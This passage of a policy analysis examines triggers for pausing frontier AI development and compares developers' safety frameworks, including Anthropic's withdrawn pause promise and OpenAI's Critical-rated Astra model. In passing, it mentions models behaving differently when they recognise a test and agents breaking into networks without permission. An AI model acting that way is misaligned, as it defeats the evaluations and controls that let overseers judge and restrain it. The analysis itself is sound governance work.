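A capability trigger depends on a test of what a model can do, such as whether it can carry out a simulated cyberattack, and can fire before anyone outside the company has used the model. The developer may object that the test was too easy, or that success in a test doesn't carry over to real crimes. The wording of the threshold can also give the developer room to avoid stopping. Amazon's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, sets the threshold at "material uplift" beyond public research and tools. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also defines thresholds relative to existing tools. Under this definition, the threshold rises each time a rival releases a capable model. Withdrawing one model does achieve little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere, but if every company reasons this way,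 none will stop.

A capability trigger also covers only the abilities that its author thought to list. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a long simulated cyberattack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classed the model as "High" under its own policy and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. The policy therefore did not require any precautions in response, though Anthropic was still free to take them.

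The amount of computing that goes into training can serve as a rough stand-in for capability. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A developer can estimate this figure before training begins, so the trigger can fire very early, but it can miss progress that comes from better methods. Anthropic's models improved unusually fast in the year to October 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

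A developer can instead promise to stop when the estimated risk exceeds some level. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. Risk is closer than capability to what people care about, because an estimate of it can account for safeguards and likely misuse. Experts can also estimate risk before a model exists. But nobody can measure it directly. An estimate of the risk that a model will help terrorists might multiply four probabilities: that a group tries, that the model gives useful help, that the group gets the materials, and that the weapon works. Halving all four cuts the estimate to a sixteenth. A developer could therefore get below the threshold by changing assumptions that no outsider can refute.

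An incident trigger calls for a stop after a logged event, such as an agent breaking into a network without permission. Such events are hard to deny, and they prompt people to act. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), growth in the company's safety and alignment work picked up significantly after its response to a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. But the stop comes only after the event, so an incident trigger is useless against a danger whose first instance would be a catastrophe. The developer can still argue that the test was badly set up, or that the event fell just short of the severity in the rule.

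A missing safeguard can trigger a stop whatever the model has done so far. The developer might have to stop if outside testers can still talk the model into giving forbidden help, or if an audit finds that thieves could copy the weights. This kind of trigger can apply before release, and the developer can fix the problem that set it off. Disputes are usually about what counts as adequate protection. A developer can claim that a different protection is just as good, or hire less determined testers.

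Finally, a system might be allowed to run only until a set date unless somebody with authority renews the approval. This trigger doesn't depend on measuring the model, so it takes effect even if nobody has noticed a problem. It also shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must show that the system is safe enough to continue. However, renewal can become a formality, and the rules may let the operator carry on while it waits for a decision. New York's Indian Point 2 nuclear reactor reached its licence's expiry date in September 2013, but it kept running lawfully because its owner had applied for renewal in good time. The regulator did not grant the renewal until 2018.

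### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment takes effect when an AI system has a specified capability and the safeguard for it is missing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea and encouraged companies to adopt it, worked through an example in his 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

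Karnofsky's "tripwire" is the ability to advise someone on making a weapon of mass destruction, where that person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 per cent. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent determined users from getting such advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't do both must not release or even store the model until it can. Karnofsky expects this would probably mean pausing further development once a model showed signs of approaching the tripwire.

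Nobody can directly test whether an AI model could help someone carry out a biological or chemical attack, because volunteers would have to make and release real weapons. Researchers could instead ask novices to do comparable laboratory work with a harmless substitute, or have a human expert play the part of a future AI and see where the advice helps most. In 2024, the most common method was to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. Answering these questions is easier than advising a weapon-maker, so a poor score is fairly good evidence that the model can't give such advice, but a good score is only weak evidence that it can. Karnofsky therefore suggests that developers leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest the model is close to having this ability. Even a poor score can mislead if the testers did not prompt the model well or give it the right tools.

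People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can accept the same if-then commitment, because it requires little beyond testing if the danger never appears. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to keep companies away from large commercial opportunities, and he wanted regulation to follow. He suggested that, in the meantime, a developer could include an escape clause that releases it from its commitment if a rival that isn't following such a commitment is close to building a more capable model. The clause addresses the fear of falling behind, but a developer that judges its rivals' progress for itself can nearly always find a rival that fits. Karnofsky also thought if-then commitments were a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents.

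The idea has since spread widely, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes if-then commitments as a key part of developers' frontier safety frameworks. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) says they settle who acts and how, without anyone having to predict when a danger will arrive. But it argues that they only partly remove the need for prediction, and that governments should be able to verify and enforce them. Somebody still has to foresee which capability will matter, as the Mythos Preview case shows. The news site Transformer compared the commitments to a blueprint, proposed by AI researchers, that would match policy responses to possible conditions, including harms that AI had already done. Such a blueprint could cover the slowly accumulating harms that Karnofsky's framework leaves out.

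### How often an alarm is right

A buffer makes false alarms more common, and even an accurate test produces many of them when dangerous models are rare. For example, if 20 of every 1,000 models were dangerous, a test that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest would catch 18 dangerous models, miss 2, and flag 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27 per cent, would be real.

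In general, let *d* be the share of models that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the test catches, and *f* the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags. The probability that an alarm is real is

*v* = *ds* / [*ds* + (1 − *d*)*f*].

If a stop causes the same loss *C* whether or not the alarm is real, and prevents a harm *H* when it is, stopping is better on average than continuing if *vH* > *C*. In the starting case, *H* must be more than about 3.7 times *C*.

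| Case | Dangerous models | Caught | Harmless models flagged | Alarms that are real | Harm avoided must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 90% | 5% | 27% | 3.7 × cost |
| Danger is rarer | 0.2% | 90% | 5% | 3.5% | 29 × cost |
| Danger is more common | 20% | 90% | 5% | 82% | 1.2 × cost |
| Fewer false alarms | 2% | 90% | 1% | 65% | 1.5 × cost |

A developer is wrong to ignore an alarm merely because it is probably false. If a catastrophe would cost a thousand times as much as a month's pause, the pause is worthwhile even when more than 96 per cent of alarms are false. But after many false alarms, staff and regulators may stop heeding them, as people do with tornado warnings.

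One remedy is to start with a mild response, such as delaying the release for a week to run a second test. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, about 87 per cent of the models that fail both will be dangerous. But stopping only the models that fail both tests would miss nearly 4 of the 20 dangerous ones, compared with 2 for the first test alone. In practice, two tests of the same model often share flaws, so the second would add less information than these figures imply.

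### Tests that have reached their limits

This arithmetic assumes that researchers know how accurate a test is, which is becoming harder to establish for the best models. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, record which tasks a model completes, and fit a curve to the results. The curve has the form

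*p*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ],

where *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the time horizon.

Researchers can locate *h* only if the model fails enough of the long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A developer that had promised to stop at a 24-hour horizon could not have known whether it had to. METR later warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with its tasks at the time.

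The human times are uncertain too. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting them could lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. In a January list of the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks.

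METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but people have to judge the open-ended ones, which gives a developer more grounds to dispute the results.

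Test results may also be a poor guide to how well AI does ordinary work. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 35 per cent of its research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A trigger set to fire when AI has an even chance of completing an eight-hour task would have fired for Opus 4.6 in February, on METR's central estimate, but not for OpenAI's agents at their real work eight months later. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

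Perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed as a basis for common limits, measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, so a limit on perplexity would have missed it.

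### A threshold inside the margin of error

Even when a threshold is numerical, people can disagree about whether it has been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The Indian Express reports that METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company and found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That range includes the threshold of 2.

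The result also depends on which models and which causes of the speed-up one counts. Including Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most, but not all, of the speed-up to AI. If AI accounted for two-thirds of the extra pace, it alone would have multiplied the pace by only 1.6.

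METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The next day it told the US securities regulator that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

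Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public having to trust METR's summary. A developer could at least decide in advance what to do when a threshold falls inside the margin of error. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a threshold of 2 would count as met under a rule based on the upper end, but not under one based on the lower end.

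### Fixed triggers for banks

American banking law has used fixed triggers since 1991. Before that, regulators had wide discretion over weak banks and preferred to work with them informally. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, supervision had not improved the bank's capital or corrected the underlying problem. Many savings institutions had also just collapsed, and Congress replaced part of the regulators' discretion, including their freedom to delay enforcement, with "prompt corrective action". Under *12 U.S.C. § 1831o*, regulators "shall" act to keep long-term losses to the deposit insurance fund as low as possible.

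The trigger is a bank's capital, which absorbs its losses. A bank whose total capital falls below 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets must carry out a plan to restore it. The measures become stricter below 6 per cent. If tangible equity, a narrower measure of capital, falls to 2 per cent of total assets, regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days.

The financial crisis was the first severe test of the capital triggers. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), 569 banks fell below them between January 2006 and September 2010, and 270 of those banks failed. Each failure cost the insurance fund money, and the losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as at failed banks that had never reached a trigger. The triggers had fired too late, because a bank's loans usually go bad before its capital shrinks. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised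 for no more than two quarters. Regulators had often seen the trouble earlier, since more than 80 per cent of the failed banks had been on a watch list, on average for over a year. But no trigger yet obliged them to act, and in many cases they did nothing or acted only in the last days.

These figures don't count banks that raised capital in time to avoid the triggers. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques (2001) found that banks increased their capital in response to the law during the 1990s without taking on more credit risk. The rule probably made banks more careful, but it did not end costly delay. Rebel Cole and Lawrence White (2017) estimated that closing failed banks earlier could have saved more than a third of what they cost the insurance fund. GAO recommended that regulators consider adding an earlier trigger, such as one based on the quality of a bank's loans.

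### Circuit breakers on stock markets

Stock exchanges use triggers that leave almost nothing to interpret. US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under current rules, except late in the day, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent halts it for another 15. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next day.

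In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the 7 per cent trigger fired on four days. Trading resumed after each halt, and the index never reached the 20 per cent trigger, though it closed 12 per cent down on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded in 2021 that the breakers had worked as intended and had not caused a rush to sell before the halts. The exchanges were partly evaluating their own rule, and nobody can observe how prices would have moved without the halts.

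China's experience with circuit breakers was much worse. From January 2016, a fall of 5 per cent in the CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. The index hit both triggers on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the system that evening. Investors appeared to be selling faster for fear that the market would close before they could get out, and because the two triggers were so close together, they could expect the second halt soon after the first. Bad economic news and a falling currency were also pushing prices down, so it is uncertain how much the circuit breaker added to the fall.

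A developer that expects a stop might hurry to finish a training run or release a model early. It would have less reason to hurry if the stop also covered work already under way.

Banks and exchanges have advantages that AI developers lack. Accountants have detailed rules for measuring capital, and anyone can look up a share index, but developers have no agreed measure of dangerous capability. Regulators can check a capital threshold against hundreds of bank failures, whereas there are few frontier models and no record of AI catastrophes to learn from. A market-wide breaker stops all traders at once, but when one AI developer stops, its rivals can carry on. Fifteen minutes may be enough for traders to find out what is happening, but even a month's pause doesn't make a dangerous model safer unless somebody uses the time to fix it. If regulators close a bank too late, the insurance fund can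 repay depositors, but nothing comparable could undo a catastrophe.

### When work may resume

A trading halt ends after a fixed time, while an undercapitalised bank must restore its capital to at least the adequate level. An AI developer could likewise end a stop on a set date or when a condition is met. A date suits a stop that gives people time to investigate, but on its own it lets the developer resume with the danger unchanged. A condition can require the developer to remove the danger, but may take years to meet. Karnofsky's condition is that determined users reliably fail to get help with weapons. When he wrote, nobody knew how to make models refuse dangerous requests reliably without also refusing nearly everything else, and he saw no guarantee of a solution by any particular date.

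Without a set condition for resuming, a company cannot tell whether a stop has achieved its purpose, and the costs grow each week. Staff who want to resume can say that the company has been careful enough, and nobody can prove them wrong, so the stop lasts until money or patience runs out.

A board can also decide against a stop because it has no clear end. Suppose a month's pause costs 1 unit, the harm avoided would be 50 units, and only 27 per cent of alarms are real. The pause is worthwhile if the harm is more than 3.7 times the cost, which it is here. But if the board fears that the stop will last two years at the same monthly cost, the harm would have to exceed 89 units, so the board does better to carry on. A clear condition for resuming could therefore make a board more willing to stop, provided the developer can realistically meet it.

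The developer should not be able to meet the condition for lifting a stop by repeating the original test until the model passes. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time, and the developer makes small changes between attempts that leave the model dangerous. If the results are independent, the model has a 52 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of passing at least once in seven attempts. The condition should specify what the developer must repair and limit the number of retests, at least some of which should be new to the developer. It should also name who decides whether the developer has met it, and say what happens to the model if the developer has not met it by a certain date.

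## What developers have promised in writing

The leading developers' published policies mostly rely on capability triggers, and each company decides for itself whether a model has reached one. In 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which it had never had to keep, and OpenAI released a model that had reached the highest danger level in its own policy.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai among the signatories.

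Each company agreed to set thresholds for severe risk and to explain how it would stay below them. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* allows a company to develop and deploy a model further only if the company assesses that the remaining risk is below its threshold. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

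That sentence makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the promise to halt. The companies were to define their thresholds, in consultation with governments and others, before a summit in France in early 2025. But each company makes the final decision on its thresholds and measures its own risk, and no outside body has the authority to rule that a company has broken its promise. A company can therefore keep its promise by setting a high threshold or raising it later.

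### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), described the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

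The second version kept this commitment but loosened the testing behind it. Anthropic now had to test its models thoroughly every six months instead of every three. It no longer had to use tests chosen in advance, or to show a fixed safety margin between the models it had tested and more powerful ones. At the same time, it voluntarily disclosed that it had missed some of the old requirements. Anthropic (2026) still lists these lapses in its log of revisions. One round of tests was three days late, and the tests in one field were not designed to establish the safety margin. Anthropic said the lapses posed minimal risk and that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The lapses were minor, but the new version relaxed both of the requirements that Anthropic had missed.

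In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security levels so that it no longer had to protect model weights from theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. The argument is reasonable, but an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic would have made it if the release had been a year away.

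By February 2026 the company was also finding it hard to tell whether models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It replaced the policy two weeks later.

### What replaced the promise

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February. This version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every developer should do. The recommendations for all developers are stricter, and include making a strong argument that a model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. But in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (*Responsible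 Scaling Policy*, 2026).

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automating AI research, which it calls highly capable models. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

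In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can already make such an argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

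Neither promise requires Anthropic to delay if one careless rival is close behind, which is when the temptation to continue is greatest. Anthropic also has no duty to delay if it lacks good evidence about its rivals, which is likely when companies keep their best models secret. The promises do not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but could not automate AI research. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against that danger, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

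Anthropic told the US securities regulator in November that it had met the threshold for automated research, so its duty to delay probably now depends mainly on what it believes about its rivals. Because OpenAI is also releasing very capable models, Anthropic would find it hard to show that no competitor was near.

After readers asked about the wording, Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It now adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the two promises do not cover. Any company is free to pause without a policy, though these statements may honestly describe Anthropic's intentions.

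Most of the new duties are about planning and disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is continuing. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports on one of these goals. In February the company set a target date of 1 January 2027 for being able to find ways round its biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. This is real progress that the public can follow, although Anthropic chose the goal and assessed its own work.

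Anthropic has since made more promises about the speed of AI development. Its October roadmap includes a policy framework on how fast development should proceed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In late November, Amodei said the company would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future models, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Unlike the duty to delay, this waiting period does not depend on evidence about competitors.

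### Why Anthropic changed its policy, and what critics say

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If it paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it could no longer study the most advanced models or influence the rest of the industry. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, made the same argument, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026). Anthropic also found its thresholds less clear in practice than on paper. Its biology tests, for instance, could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one, so they could not provide the clear limits it had hoped would persuade governments to act. The Trump administration had also made a strict federal law unlikely in the near future.

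The company still credits the old policy with forcing it to build stronger protections. GovAI notes that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky, an early advocate of if-then commitments, supported the change. He now thinks specific commitments were the wrong strategy and favours ambitious goals instead.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing openly and in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he says people had relied on them, and abandoning them makes it harder for developers and governments to trust one another in future. He also points out that Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when it made the commitments, which illustrates how a company's promises can pass to people who did not make them and may not feel bound by them.

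In a second post, Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. He also cites the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who argued that if Anthropic fails to meet the standards it recommends to everyone, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed. TuttoTech reports another worry, that without fixed thresholds the risk could rise gradually without setting off an alarm, which is how NASA came to accept damaged seals on the space shuttle.

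A lone pause might achieve little, as Anthropic says, but the company's earlier policies already made some allowance for reckless rivals. The first let it loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor. A footnote in the second said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause and relied on that exception if a careless rival caught up. Instead, it benefited from the trust the promise brought, then withdrew the promise as dangerous capabilities came closer. Anthropic says it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless rivals moved ahead. It therefore changed the promise before breaking it. Any government that had counted on the company to stop learned of the change in February, with time to adjust,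 which was better than finding out in the middle of an emergency.

The change allows Anthropic to continue when the risk is above the level it recommends for the industry. Doing so would break its Seoul commitment if those recommendations count as its own thresholds, but nobody has the authority to decide whether they do.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), says it limited the release or further development of models according to their level of risk. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each field has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during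 development if the model reaches Critical.

OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. For AI that improves itself, one test is whether OpenAI can make a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a speed-up of 1.9 times, would be close to Anthropic's threshold and far from OpenAI's, though the two companies measure progress differently.

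At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 OpenAI had not written that standard, so it could end a halt partly by writing one, though the framework also requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

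OpenAI also made an exception, reported in the headline of *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). It may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

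### Astra reaches the threshold

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first model to do so.

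Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* calls it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and lists stronger protections, including stricter isolation and encryption during development. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks. In November OpenAI rated a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical. It built this model to find and exploit security flaws and offered it only to vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

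Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads the condition for ending the halt. On the company's reading, it stopped the work that was not secure enough, strengthened its safeguards and then resumed. The framework doesn't forbid releasing a Critical model that has adequate protection. But fewer than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release. OpenAI set the standard and decided that it had met it, while it had a valuable model waiting to be released. Government tests before release could show what Astra was capable of, but OpenAI still decided how much protection was enough.

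On 18 August, between the warning and the release, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Much of the text dated from 2023, and OpenAI's models were now reaching thresholds that had once been distant, The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The changes OpenAI described were stricter. They included safeguards earlier in development and new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Revising a policy just as a model reaches its highest threshold invites suspicion, but a company that only wanted to get round its policy would have had little reason to accept that overhead.

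OpenAI described its practices again on 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It said it confines models in isolated environments during research, monitors them closely when its staff use them, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them. It does not appear to have published the rewritten framework, so the 2025 text remains the clearest statement of its promises.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

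Google DeepMind promised in 2024 that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would pause further development or deployment, or take additional precautions such as more precise tests. The second option made the promise to pause much weaker. In 2025 the company revised the framework to add that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

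In its February 2025 framework, Meta says it will stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta cannot reduce the risk. This leaves a large exception, because a model does not uniquely enable an attack that a rival's model could already enable.

xAI's 2025 framework has unusually specific numbers. For example, the company aims to keep its models' rate of dishonest answers below one in two on a standard test. An outsider can check a figure like that, but a model that lies almost half the time would pass. The temporary shutdown that xAI says it "may" carry out is reserved for an imminent threat.

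### The policies compared

The table shows the promises closest to a stop. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe their frameworks of 2025.

| Policy | Trigger | Action promised | Who decides | Who can amend | Exception for competitors | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A model that can automate AI research, plus evidence about rivals | Delay until the safety case is strong or matches rivals' | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board | No duty to delay if a careless rival is close | Outside review of heavily redacted reports on highly capable models |
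| OpenAI, version 2 | Critical capability in one of three fields | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Company leadership | The company | May lower safeguards if a rival lacks them | Tests by outsiders; embedded assessors since November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | A critical capability level | Apply safeguards before release | Internal councils | The company | Adoption may depend on other developers | At the company's choice |
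| Meta | A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Stop development | Senior managers | The company | Implied by "uniquely" | At the company's choice |
| xAI | An imminent threat | "May" shut the system down | The company | The company | Unnecessary, since the action is optional | At the company's choice |

Anthropic has the most elaborate decision-making rules. An employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversees the policy. If the company justifies going ahead largely by citing risks that other developers already create, the Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to choose some of its directors. The board must consult the Trust before amending the policy but does not need its consent.

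Exceptions for competitors can weaken everybody's safeguards together. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, and three developers scored 9, 8 and 3. If the two careful companies promised only to remain better than the worst, both could drop to 4 and keep their word. OpenAI's further condition, that a change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, should prevent some of this. But each company could argue that weakening its own safeguards added little to the danger the careless developer had already created.

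### What it costs to break these promises

Under the earlier condition, a developer has reason to keep a promise to stop only if the expected penalty, *q*(1 − *r*)*P*, is at least as large as its gain from continuing, *G*. No outsider can impose a fine for breaking most of these promises, so *P* is mainly lost trust among staff, customers and governments.

Anthropic's change of policy gives a rough idea of how much that trust is worth. In February the company gave up its best-known promise, and Mowshowitz notes that nearly all mainstream coverage described this as a retreat on safety. The loss of trust clearly did not ruin the company, which investors valued at $2 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November, and later at about $1.3 trillion. Nobody knows what it would have been worth if it had kept the promise, and secretly breaking a promise might do more damage than openly withdrawing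 it.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. A model that brought in $10 billion a year would earn that in 53 minutes, so even a fine that was certain to be imposed would not outweigh the gain from keeping the model running for a day. Because the law penalises developers for breaking their own rules, it also gives them a reason to write vague ones. Anthropic says it addresses SB 53's requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a departure from that policy might not count as a violation.

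Promises about procedure are more likely to satisfy the condition. If Anthropic failed to publish a Risk Report within six months, anyone could see that it was late, so *q* would be close to 1. The company would also gain little by skipping it. Anthropic must show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, protect staff who report breaches from retaliation, and commission an outside review about once a year of its compliance with the main procedures. These rules make a breach harder to hide, but they mostly oblige the company to explain its decisions. It could follow all of them and still continue to develop a dangerous model.

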